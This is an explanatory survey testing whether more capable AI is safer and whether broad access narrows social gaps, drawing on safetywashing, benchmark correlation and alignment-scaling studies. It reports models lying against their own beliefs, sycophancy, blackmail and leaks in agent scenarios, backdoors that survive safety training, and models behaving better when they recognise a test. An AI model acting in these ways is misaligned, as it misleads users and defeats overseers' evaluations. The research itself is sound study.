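# Whether more capable AI is safer and more inclusive, and who benefits from access to it

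## What the two claims say and how they can be tested

Large language models are programs that learn from huge collections of text and can hold a conversation, write software, summarise documents or carry out longer tasks for a user. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep releasing more capable versions and offer many of them to anyone with an internet connection. Two claims about this progress are common in essays, keynote speeches and government statements. The safety claim is that AI systems become safer as they become more capable. The access claim is that giving everyone access to powerful AI narrows the gap between people who are ahead and people who are behind.

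Both claims support continuing to build AI and spreading the results widely, and sometimes the same person makes both. But the evidence for them has little in common. Tests of models provide evidence about the safety claim, while testing the access claim requires studying who gets hold of a tool, what they do with it, and what happens to their work and income afterwards. Each claim also combines several statements, some of which could be true while others are false.

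### The safety claim

Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur behind the XPRIZE competitions, makes one of the strongest versions of the safety claim in *Why Smarter AI May Mean Safer AI* (Diamandis, 2026): "as AI becomes more intelligent, alignment becomes easier, not harder". Alignment here roughly means getting a system to act as people intend. Diamandis argues that stronger models are better at working out what a person meant and less likely to go wrong by taking instructions too literally. He also argues that an intelligent agent would cooperate with the people, institutions and other AIs around it, because it would find that cooperation served it better than conflict. It would avoid irreversible steps because it would be unsure about what ultimately matters. Finally, he argues that if reasoning can discover moral truths, a good enough reasoner should tend towards them.

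Diamandis himself raises the main objection, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and goals vary independently, so a highly intelligent system could pursue something nobody wants. He answers that this may be true in principle and false in practice, because real systems grow out of human language and human feedback and are not random draws from the space of possible minds. This answer is reasonable, but it makes safety depend on the material a model learned from and the way its developers trained it, while intelligence only helps the training work. He more or less accepts this when he adds that "none of this makes alignment automatic".

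Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, bases his version of the claim on how new computing power is used. Ticong (2025) reported in *AI Isn't Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia's CEO Tells Rogan* that Huang said systems had become "100 times more capable" and that the extra capacity was going into reasoning and self-correction. In his account, models break a problem into parts, check whether they are certain, and do more research if they are not. This is an argument about accuracy. A model that checks its own work should make fewer mistakes, but it won't necessarily be less likely to help a fraudster.

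People who work on alignment tend to make a weaker claim. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that "as models become more capable, they are also more aligned", but that the improvement does not keep up with the higher stakes. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is also optimistic, but in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) he credits simple, deliberate interventions in training. He also points out that developers could just as easily train an equally intelligent malicious model. OpenAI similarly cautions in *How we think about safety and alignment* that "intelligence alone is not a guarantee for positive transformation".

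The strong claim is that capability itself makes models safer, and the weak one is that newer models happen to be both more capable and safer. Comparing successive releases can support only the weak claim. A new model usually differs from the old one in both capability and how much safety work its developers did, and comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two.

### Capability and alignment

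Capability means how well a model performs tasks in general. Researchers usually summarise it using scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. These summaries hide some unevenness across tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to produce, calls current capabilities "jagged" because a system may answer expert-level science questions correctly and then miscount the objects in a picture.

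Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, often stands in for capability. The numbers are so large that researchers count in powers of ten, so a model trained with 10²⁵ operations used ten times the compute of one trained with 10²⁴. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* lists computation, training data and better algorithms as the main ingredients of predictable improvement. Compute is convenient because it is a single number that doesn't depend on the choice of test, but it is becoming a rougher guide to capability. Bengio and colleagues note that more and more of the gains come from refining a model after its initial training or letting it compute for longer before it answers, and a count of initial training operations misses most of that.

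A safety property is one measurable aspect of safe behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, being honest, or staying within the permissions a user has granted. These properties need separate measurements because they may not change together. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures truthfulness separately from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and from a model's answers to questions about its dispositions. Its design also comes closer to testing the strong claim than a comparison of commercial releases would. The researchers train models of different sizes, up to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), towards a preregistered target for each property, and examine how the result changes with size.

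Alignment is the hardest of these terms to pin down. The working definition here is the degree to which a model's behaviour follows the intentions and values its developers and users want it to follow. Others use the word quite differently, and Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, sort the usage into three ideals:

- **Task reliability.** A system is aligned if it does what people want it to do, and misaligned to the extent that its output falls short of the most competent output possible.
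- **Social judiciousness.** A system is misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create or worsen undesirable trends in society.
- **Takeover avoidance.** A system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world, with the main fear being a future system that hides its aims until humans can no longer stop it.

If safety means task reliability, the claim that more capable AI is safer is true by definition. A more capable model does more of what people ask, so it counts as more aligned, and no experiment could show otherwise. This definition makes it possible to present a general gain in capability as progress on safety, which critics call safetywashing. If safety means avoiding takeover, the claim could easily be false, because the danger is that a model becomes competent enough to take over.

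Jha and colleagues distinguish between harms from incompetence and harms from misdirected competence. An invented medical fact is an example of the first, and one would expect such harms to shrink as models improve. The second kind occurs when a model plans well in pursuit of the wrong goal or does skilled work for a criminal, and a better model makes it worse. The same technical advance can count as progress on one kind of harm and a setback on the other. Fewer invented facts means less misinformation, but researchers who worry about AI takeover may object that the greater competence also helps a misaligned system scheme against its overseers. Before looking at any data, it is reasonable to expect the safety claim to hold best for properties that depend mostly on knowledge and understanding, and worst for those that depend on what the model or its user is trying to do.

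### What "safer" could mean

In the narrowest sense, a safer model misbehaves less often. Researchers can test this by giving a weaker and a stronger model the same requests and comparing how often each one lies, falsely claims success or goes beyond what the user allowed. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. This definition suits such a test because a propensity is distinct from a model's abilities, so researchers can at least try to measure it separately. However, a capable model may recognise a test and behave better during it.

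A model can also be safer in the sense of being harder for a malicious user to misuse. The test is whether its refusals hold up against someone determined to get round them. A model might be honest with ordinary users and still comply with a harmful request that is cleverly worded. The risk of misuse also depends on how much the model helps an attacker who gets past its refusals, which tends to grow with capability. Uplift studies measure this help by comparing how people perform a task with the model and with a baseline, such as an internet search. Refusals offer less protection in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because a malicious user can retrain the model to stop refusing.

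Most people probably care about whether total expected harm falls. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. Expected harm is the probability of each harm multiplied by its severity, added up over everything the system does. A lower rate of misbehaviour reduces this total only if increases in the number of uses and in the damage a single failure can do don't together outweigh it. Barak's remark about the stakes is about this total.

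Which harms should count when judging safety is open to dispute. OpenAI lists misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption as possible failures, and mentions rising inequality under societal disruption. On a definition that broad, the safety claim includes part of the access claim, because a system that widened social gaps would be less safe for that reason alone.

### The access claim

Huang has made the access claim repeatedly. At a trade fair in Taipei in 2023, he said "We have closed the digital divide", reasoning that anyone could now program a computer by talking to it (Fortune, 2023). In Paris two years later, he called AI "the greatest equalizer of people the world has ever created" (AP, *Nvidia Chief Calls AI 'The Greatest Equalizer'*, 2025). In a speech to graduates in May 2026, he seemed to treat the divide as still open, saying that computing and intelligence can "truly reach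 everyone and close the technology divide" (Leib, *'Your Career Starts at the Beginning of the AI Revolution'*, written for Nvidia, 2026).

In *Our principles*, Sam Altman (2026), the chief executive of OpenAI, expects that putting easy-to-use AI with plenty of computing power "into the hands of everyone" will let people create new value and "massively improve quality-of-life for everyone". This differs slightly from Huang's claim: everyone could gain while the gap stayed the same or grew, so Altman could be right even if Huang is wrong. Governments have made the claim more cautiously. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, endorsed by 92 countries and organisations, describes AI as having "the potential to uplift all sections of society" (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026).

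Some advocates combine the two claims. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, argues that spreading AI capabilities widely makes us safer because concentrated power is the greatest risk. He acknowledges that many people in AI safety would prefer fewer models under tight control. If they are right, widening access makes AI less safe.

### What "inclusive" could mean

Inclusiveness here means how evenly a system's quality, availability and benefits are spread across social groups. In one sense, an inclusive system treats groups alike, so it doesn't stereotype them or favor an applicant because of a name. In another sense, it works equally well for them, so a question in Swahili gets as good an answer as the same question in English. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these senses by listing quality-of-service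 harms separately from representational harms, which concern how a system portrays groups, and allocational harms, which concern how it distributes opportunities and resources.

Equal treatment and equal quality can conflict. A system that replies to everyone in English treats all its users identically but serves many of them badly. Even a system that achieves both might not benefit every group equally, because one group can't afford it or has no work it helps with. The access claim is about ending up better off, so tests of bias or language quality can detect one obstacle but can't establish the claim.

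A tool makes a person better off only if the person can obtain it (access), takes it up (use) and gains from using it (benefit). The share of a group that benefits is the product of the rates at these three steps, so gaps between groups at each step compound. Take two groups of 100 people, with invented numbers. In the richer group, 90 people have access, 80% of those use the tool and 80% of the users gain from it, so about 58 people benefit. In the poorer group, 70 have access, 60% of those use it and 60% of the users gain, so about 25 benefit. The richer group has about 1.3 times as many people with access, but about 2.3 times as many who benefit. If the rate at any step is zero for a group, nobody in that group benefits, however high the other rates are.

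Advocates of wide access mostly know this, judging by the conditions they attach. The New Delhi signatories call affordable connectivity a prerequisite, which is about access, and ask for training in relevant skills, which is about use. Altman says governments may need to consider new economic models so that everyone can share in the value created, which is about benefit. These are large conditions, and making a better model does not by itself meet any of them.

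Each kind of study can test only part of the chain. An experiment that gives every participant the same tool and compares them with people who got nothing can show whether weaker performers gain more than stronger ones, which is called the levelling effect. But the experiment itself provides the access, and usually most of the motivation to use the tool. A survey of who uses AI covers those earlier steps but provides little evidence about whether users are better off. Neither measures effects on people who never use the tool themselves, such as a patient whose doctor takes notes with a language model, an example given by Ziems and colleagues.

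### Two ways to measure a gap

Suppose one person earns 20 and another earns 100, and after both adopt a new tool they earn 30 and 130. The richer person used to earn 5 times as much and now earns about 4.3 times as much, so the relative gap has narrowed. But the absolute gap has widened from 80 to 100.

The ratio falls whenever the poorer person's percentage gain is larger, as it was here, at 50% against 30%. The difference falls only if the poorer person gains more in absolute terms, which is much harder from a low start. To keep the difference at 80, the person on 20 would have had to reach 50, a rise of 150%. The wider the initial gap, the more room there is for the two measures to move in opposite directions, so a report that AI "narrows the gap" is hard to interpret unless it specifies whether the gap is a ratio or a difference.

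### Older ideas about technology and gaps

The access claim conflicts with some well-established ideas. In 1970, the media researchers Tichenor, Donohue and Olien proposed the knowledge gap hypothesis. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Knowledge Gap Perspective* (Morisco, 2026) quotes their argument that when information spreads through a society, people of higher socioeconomic status "tend to acquire this information at a faster rate" than people of lower status. Giving everyone more information can therefore widen the gap. Critics say the hypothesis never clearly defined what counts as knowledge, but it has shaped research on the subject for decades.

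Researchers on the digital divide shifted the question from knowledge to technology. They studied who could get computers and internet connections, and how people differed in skill and in what they did online. Huang's 2023 remark is about one skill barrier, the need to know a programming language, and removing it leaves the other barriers in place. Morisco suggests that generative AI adds another, because users have to judge whether to believe the answers it produces. He assumes that more educated people will question those answers more, while less educated people will rely on them more directly. This proposal is conceptual, and he has no data for it. If he is right, the gap lies in how much people benefit from using AI, which figures on access would not show.

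Economists use a similar idea, skill-biased technical change, to explain wages. It is technology that makes skilled workers more productive relative to everyone else, so employers want more of them and pay them more. It has been a leading explanation of why the wage gap between American college graduates and other workers widened from about 1980, as computers spread through workplaces. For the access claim to hold, AI must have the opposite effect, supplying expertise that less skilled workers lack and adding less to what skilled workers can already do.

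## Why capability and safety scores rise together

Models that do well on tests of knowledge and reasoning also tend to do well on many tests that researchers use to measure safety. People who believe more capable AI is safer explain this in several ways, and some of their explanations imply quite different kinds of improvement in behaviour.

### Arguments that capability brings safety

The simplest argument, made by Diamandis, is that a stronger model is less likely to take instructions too literally. It should also make fewer plain mistakes, such as deleting the wrong files because it misread a command. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study led by researchers at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, accepts that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, but says they could also do more harm in malicious hands.

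A capable model can also reason about rules. If developers write down how they want it to behave, it can apply those rules to cases they never thought of. OpenAI relied on this in its 2024 work on deliberative alignment, in which its o1 model reasoned about a written safety specification before answering. Safety results improved when the model had more computing power to reason with. A similar argument applies to bias, since a model that understands what racism is can follow an instruction to avoid it.

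But understanding a rule is different from being disposed to follow it. Ren and colleagues list the claim that smarter AI will be more moral among several "dubious intuitive arguments", along with the evidence that more intelligent people tend to be more prosocial. They counter with the example of sociopaths, who can be intelligent and know what is moral without acting on it.

The remaining argument is that capable models help with safety research. Anthropic says a major reason it exists is the need to study frontier models, the most capable of their time. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. One 2026 analysis tested this idea on 521 safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025, using a language model to grade how far each central result depended on frontier capability. Of the 477 that received a grade, only 13 (2.7%) needed a frontier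 model. Stronger models materially improved another 32.9% without being necessary. The other 64.4% used either no model or one behind the frontier. Among the most cited quarter, 7.3% needed a frontier model and 47.9% benefited from stronger ones.

These grades are rough. The analyst checked ten by hand and agreed exactly with five. The other five differed by one step on a four-step scale, and none of those involved the top grade. The sample also leaves out unpublished work inside AI companies, which is probably where dependence on frontier models is greatest. Even so, the results are much more consistent with stronger models helping safety research than with safety research having to wait for them. This kind of help benefits a model only if its developers apply the findings, so it gives no reason to think that a more capable model is safer in itself.

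### Turning benchmark scores into one correlation

Ren and colleagues wanted to replace such arguments with a measurement. They put models' scores on twelve capability benchmarks, including school maths problems, medical exam questions and tests of common sense, in a matrix B, with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. They then rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1 so that benchmarks with widely spread scores wouldn't count for more than those with tightly bunched scores.

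They then used principal component analysis to summarise each row in a single number. The method finds a set of weights, one per benchmark, for which the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. (The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give larger differences.) This set of weights is the first principal component, and a model's capability score is its weighted total:

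capability score of model i = w₁Bᵢ₁ + w₂Bᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂Bᵢ₁₂

If models that do well on one benchmark do well on all of them, the weights are similar and the score is close to an ordinary average. Among the chat models, the scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 to 4.85 for Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B.

Finally, the researchers compared this score with each safety benchmark, after reversing any scale on which a higher number means less safe. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. When there are no ties, the formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's rank on this score and its rank on the safety benchmark.

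Five invented models might have capability ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and safety ranks 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5. Only the third and fourth models' ranks differ, each by one place, so the squared differences add up to 2. The correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9, which Ren and colleagues would report as 90%. It would be the same whether the safety scores ran from 10 to 90 or from 50 to 51, so Ren and colleagues also look at the slope, or how much the safety score changes as capability rises.

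They applied the method to 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 26 chat models, which developers have tuned further to follow instructions and hold conversations. The single capability score explained 78.3% of the variance in benchmark results among the base models and 70.8% among the chat models. For base models, its correlation with training compute was 96.5%.

As an example of a high correlation, they cite the 81.5% between scores on the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests. Capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average in chat models, so a safety benchmark in that range is about as closely tied to capability as another capability benchmark. They treat anything below 40% as low.

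### What the 2024 tests found

Around half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. The table shows some results from Ren and colleagues. A positive number means that more capable models scored as safer, and a negative one that they scored as less safe.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 70.3% | 82.2% |
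| ANLI | Language questions designed to fool older models | 74.5% | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 69.7% | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in a conversation | 64.2% | 78.7% |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Questions about social groups, with the answer in the text | 83.6% | 76.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 14.1% | 33.2% |
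| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | −31.6% | 28.5% |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat refusals | −79.2% | −31.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Questions about social groups, with no answer in the text | 30.8% | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −65.6% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −92.5% | −87.5% |

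MT-Bench is the clearest example of how an alignment test can end up measuring capability. It consists of 80 questions with follow-ups, and a language model grades the answers by criteria meant to match human preferences. People prefer correct and useful answers, so more capable models score higher. For the same reason, scores on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, had a 62.1% correlation with capability. Both tests measure alignment in the sense of task reliability, and in that sense the claim that more capable AI is safer holds up well.

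The results for bias depend heavily on the test. In the ambiguous half of BBQ, the passage doesn't contain the answer, and a model should decline to guess from someone's race or gender. In the disambiguated half, the passage contains the answer, so the task is largely reading comprehension. Among chat models, the correlation with capability was −37.3% for the ambiguous half and 76.8% for the disambiguated half. The low correlations are uncertain, because with only 26 models, 30% in either direction is hard to distinguish from zero, and both ambiguous BBQ and CrowS-Pairs changed sign between base and chat models.

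The strongest negative correlations between capability and safety come from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Models score as safer on WMDP when they get more answers wrong, so a negative correlation is almost guaranteed. The correlation still reflects a real difference between models, since a model that knows more biology also knows more dangerous biology. The scoring doesn't explain the result for sycophancy, where more capable models were more likely to give the answer the user seemed to want.

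Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge tend to follow capability while tests of behavioural tendencies may not. This fits the distinction between harms of incompetence and harms of misdirected competence, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring. ANLI and the jailbreak tests are both classed as tests of robustness to attack, and much the same argument could be made for either, yet their correlations with capability in chat models were 81.5% and −31.4% respectively.

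Whether more capable models appear better calibrated can depend on the formula used to measure calibration. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as is one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. But their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, because the score also improves when a model is right more often. In chat models, calibration measured by the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy on the same questions, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

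### Tests on newer models

The newest models in the 2024 study were from the same generation as Meta's Llama 3, which is now far behind the frontier. The closest thing to a replication is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which tested 53 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 56 benchmarks. It also found that model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with rankings on capability tests than with one another. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour.

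However, these four groups' correlations with capability tests were on average only 0.04 larger in absolute size than their correlations with other kinds of safety test. The difference was 0.04 for models released before October 2024 and 0.06 for later ones, so the result was not due to old models. Desai and colleagues also found that models better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones, with an average correlation of −0.42. Whether a model counts as safer therefore depends partly on whether needless refusals count against it.

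Results are less favourable to the safety claim for models acting as agents, which use tools and carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured capability with two knowledge tests on models released in 2024 and 2025. Capability had a correlation of +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When the study expanded its panel from 21 models to about 40, the correlation changed to −0.16 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and +0.34 for resisting jailbreaks.

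Such shifts are a reason to be cautious about every correlation of this kind. Wang and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models, but it was +0.02 across 18. The 2024 study used a larger sample of 26 chat models, but eight of them are different sizes of Qwen 1.5, so the sample provides less independent evidence than 26 unrelated models would.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and rank on LMArena. It uses LMArena rank as a measure of capability, whereas Ren and colleagues had examined the same leaderboard, formerly named Chatbot Arena, as a test of alignment.

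*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark on how human rights apply to people's lives, covers models from 2026 and rates capability and harm avoidance separately. GPT-6.1-sol led on capability by 0.54 points, but its harm-avoidance rating was barely better than that of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model 1.06 points behind it on capability. This is only one benchmark with 15 models, but it counts against the idea that the link between capability and safety simply gets tighter as models improve.

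### Capability or safety training?

Newer models are usually more capable and also get more safety training, so the two scores could rise together even if capability did nothing for safety. Base models offer a partial check because they haven't been tuned to refuse harmful requests. If that tuning caused the correlations, base models shouldn't show them.

On tests that depend on knowledge, scores rise with capability even in base models, which haven't had safety training. In these models, ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores both had correlations of about 70% with capability. Safety training may have raised the correlations in chat models, but it can't be the main explanation. Ren and colleagues therefore have fairly good evidence that capability itself raises scores on these tests.

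Resistance to plainly worded harmful requests, by contrast, tended to fall as capability rose. The correlation was −65.5% in base models and −18.2% in chat models, and the jailbreak results changed in the same direction between the two groups. One reading is that greater competence makes a model without safety training more useful to an attacker, and that safety training offsets much of this. Another is that the weakest base models only look safe because they produce gibberish, which counts as a failed attack. Both may be true, and neither suggests that models learn to refuse just by becoming more capable.

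Wang and colleagues also calculated the correlation between capability and safety separately for each developer with at least four models. Some correlations were positive and others negative, with averages of −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and +0.26 for resisting jailbreaks. After they adjusted for capability, which developer made a model accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in the blackmail and leak rankings and over half in the jailbreak rankings. Each developer contributed only a few models, and the two knowledge tests may miss abilities that matter for agents. But large differences between equally capable models are what one would expect if safety depended mainly on developers' choices.

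### When a test misses the property it is named after

A high correlation between capability and safety scores may mean that the safety property improves with capability, or that the safety test is actually measuring capability. The correlation would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at what the test contains.

TruthfulQA, for example, measures truthfulness, which is easy to confuse with honesty. A statement is truthful if it matches the world and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates the two by checking what a model believes and then whether it will say something else under pressure. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. Models trained with more compute tended to know more but were also more willing to contradict what they believed. Someone who treated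 TruthfulQA as a test of honesty would have concluded that models become more honest as training compute increases.

Safety scores can also rise because a model becomes competent enough to finish the task. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tests models that write plans for robots and counts a plan as safe only if the robot can carry it out and it avoids the danger. From the Llama model with 3 billion parameters to the one with 405 billion, the share of workable plans rose from 0.5% to 52.5%, while safety awareness rose only from 41.4% to 52.0%. Multiplying the two gives an overall safety rate of about 0.2% for the small model and 27% for the large one, with nearly all of the improvement coming from better planning.

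The same problem affects BBQ when researchers report plain accuracy. In one question, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that picks the man may be biased or may just reason badly, and its accuracy score is the same either way. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. Yet BBQ was the only bias benchmark in the published results for GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026.

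### Safetywashing and what to do about it

Safetywashing can happen without bad faith. Ren and colleagues describe how research can count as safety work mainly because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. Companies under public pressure have a reason to publish whichever safety scores are rising, and researchers applying for grants have a reason to describe ordinary work as safety work. Ren and colleagues' industry example is Google DeepMind, which reported results on the disambiguated half of BBQ as a safety metric for its Gemma models, although the benchmark includes that half only for comparison.

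Even the Brier score may be informative when a researcher tests two safety methods on the same model, because capability then stays roughly constant. The problem could therefore be how people use the benchmarks, but Ren and colleagues argue that norms for controlling for capability don't last. In image recognition research, early measures of robustness to corrupted pictures controlled for general accuracy, and later work drifted away from them. Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks designed to exclude capability, and they want the creators of new safety tests to publish each test's correlation with capability. They don't treat a low correlation as proof of quality, since a test can be unrelated to capability and still measure nothing useful.

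A more basic objection is that alignment may fail in situations that no benchmark covers. A model could keep its skills in a new setting but lose the goals it seemed to have learned, and good scores in familiar settings would not reveal this beforehand. Ren and colleagues answer that if this danger persists as models improve, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture it. That seems right, but it also limits what their correlations can establish, because they are based on tests that existed in 2024.

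The high correlations can be read as good news for the safety claim, and Ren and colleagues partly agree. If a benchmark measures a real safety property and its scores closely follow capability, they expect the problem to shrink as models improve, and they advise safety researchers to work on something else. They would also count a new training method as a success if it made a safety property start improving with scale. The correlations may also change without a new method. Ren and colleagues note that TruthfulQA scores followed capability less closely among weaker models, and they consider it reasonable to predict a similar change for sycophancy.

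They do not conclude from this that more capable AI is safer overall. A more capable model is better at avoiding misconceptions, but it also has more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and correlations can't show whether the benefit outweighs the risk.

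## Which safety properties improve, stall or worsen as models grow

Correlations between benchmark scores come from models that differ in age and developer as well as size, so comparing large and small models from the same family comes closer to showing the effect of size alone. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* reviews earlier studies of this kind and reports mixed results. Larger models were better calibrated, but they were also more sycophantic and easier to corrupt with poisoned training data, which attackers insert to teach bad behaviour. Resistance to jailbreaks had no relationship with size in model families from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Researchers call it inverse scaling when a property gets worse as models become larger or more capable.

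Most of these studies compared only two to five model sizes, and their definitions of safety differed. They also tended to measure how often a model misbehaves rather than how hard the misbehaviour is to correct.

### How much effort a safety target takes

Jeremy Canale, who wrote *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* alone, proposes measuring the difficulty of correction separately for each risk. The first step is to choose a test and a tolerable failure rate, such as false answers to at most 10% of questions. The alignment burden is the effort, for example in training compute, that a given training method needs to bring a model to that target. Canale models it as a power law:

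B(N) = aN^α

Here N is the model's size, a sets the overall level of the burden, and α determines how fast the burden grows with N. Making a model ten times larger multiplies its burden by 10^α, whatever the value of a.

If α is 0.5, a tenfold larger model needs 10^0.5, or about 3.2 times, as much effort. If α is 1.2, it needs about 15.8 times as much. Canale compares this with a budget that grows in proportion to model size, so the larger model's budget is ten times as large. If safety work took 5% of the smaller model's budget, it would take 1.6% of the larger model's at α = 0.5 and 7.9% at α = 1.2. After a thousandfold increase in size, the shares would be about 0.16% and 20%.

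Canale therefore says that scaling helps when α is below 1 and that "alignment debt" builds up when α is above 1. "Helps" overstates the benefit, because even at α = 0.5 the larger model takes more effort in absolute terms. A developer with a fixed safety budget would need α to be zero or less.

When a model has several problems, the one with the largest exponent eventually accounts for most of the burden of correcting them. Suppose one problem has a burden of 99 units and an exponent of 0.5, while another has a burden of 1 unit and an exponent of 1.2. In a model ten times larger, the total rises from 100 to about 329, as it would with a single exponent of 0.52. In a model 10,000 times larger, the second problem makes up 86% of the total, and each further tenfold increase in size multiplies the total by more than ten. Canale proves that estimates from small models are always too low when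 the burden is a sum of power laws with different exponents.

### Exponents for truthfulness, dispositions and sycophancy

To estimate some exponents, Canale trained a small add-on for each of a range of Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using the same method for every size and leaving the original parameters unchanged. The burden was the compute used before a model met the safety target at two checks in a row, without losing more than two points on a general knowledge test. Canale registered the targets and the rules for interpreting the results before running the experiment.

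In the truthfulness test, models chose between a true and a false answer. In the test of stated dispositions, they answered questions about seeking power or wealth, avoiding shutdown and accepting correction. In the sycophancy test, an imaginary user gave an opinion before asking a question, and an answer that matched the opinion counted as a failure. A fourth test used a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger. Canale planted one in chat models with up to 14 billion parameters and then tried to train it away.

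| Property | Failures before correction, smallest to largest model | Exponent α | Range used for the verdict | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 53% to 12% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Stated dispositions | 37–48% at every size | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy | 61% to 96% | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known | Almost always fires | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
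| Backdoor, trigger unknown | Almost always fires | No estimate | No estimate | Undetermined |

A model ten times larger needed roughly the same amount of compute to learn truthfulness and about three times as much to learn stated dispositions, well short of the tenfold increase in the budget. Larger models learned from far fewer examples, but each example took more compute to process.

Sycophancy shows why the failure rate and the effort needed to correct it should be measured separately. Before correction, the largest model agreed with the user's opinion 96% of the time, a clear case of inverse scaling. But the effort needed to correct it may have grown more slowly than the model. Two extra training runs at the largest size lowered the exponent for this growth from 0.89 to 0.83, but the result was still inconclusive.

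The truthfulness result is weaker than it looks because the largest model started at 12% false answers, close to the 10% target before any correction. Canale also tried a target of halving each model's starting rate. The exponent rose from 0.09, calculated in a comparable way for the original target, to 0.57, and its range became too wide to support a conclusion. Larger models may need little correction mainly because they can already answer more of the questions correctly.

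The advantage of size also shrank among the larger models. Canale estimated that the exponents for truthfulness and dispositions had both reached about 1 by 72 billion parameters, though with wide margins of error. A second preregistered experiment, on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, led to the same two conclusions, but the conclusion about dispositions depended on the smallest model.

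When the training examples included the backdoor's trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the hidden behaviour at every model size. Without the trigger, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. The set-up was artificial, because the safety training could counteract the backdoor but not edit the component that contained it. Even so, an exponent describes what it takes to correct a known problem, and a developer has to find the problem first. Canale didn't count the work of finding it, and for models with at least 3 billion parameters, evaluation alone took 45–71% of the computing time.

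All of these results come from one author, Canale, who tested open models with at most 72 billion parameters, mostly on questions with two possible answers. Canale makes no claim about frontier models. The experiments give much stronger support for the claim that safety properties scale differently from one another than for any particular exponent.

### Sycophancy in two generations of Gemini

Comparisons of commercial models are less controlled but more current. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) tested eight variants of Google's Gemini on 350 prompts that invited sycophancy, including demands for praise and false claims from supposed experts. A Gemini model graded 8,830 answers on a scale from 1 (neutral or suitably critical) to 5 (enthusiastic agreement).

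In the Gemini 2.5 generation, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model, averaging 1.94 against 1.71. In the 3.0 generation the order reversed, with Pro at 1.46 and Flash at 1.53, which should not have happened if size itself caused sycophancy. Google presumably changed something else, but Keough's comparison doesn't show what. Newer models weren't steadily less sycophantic either. The best 3.0 model scored 1.42, almost the same as the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 1.43.

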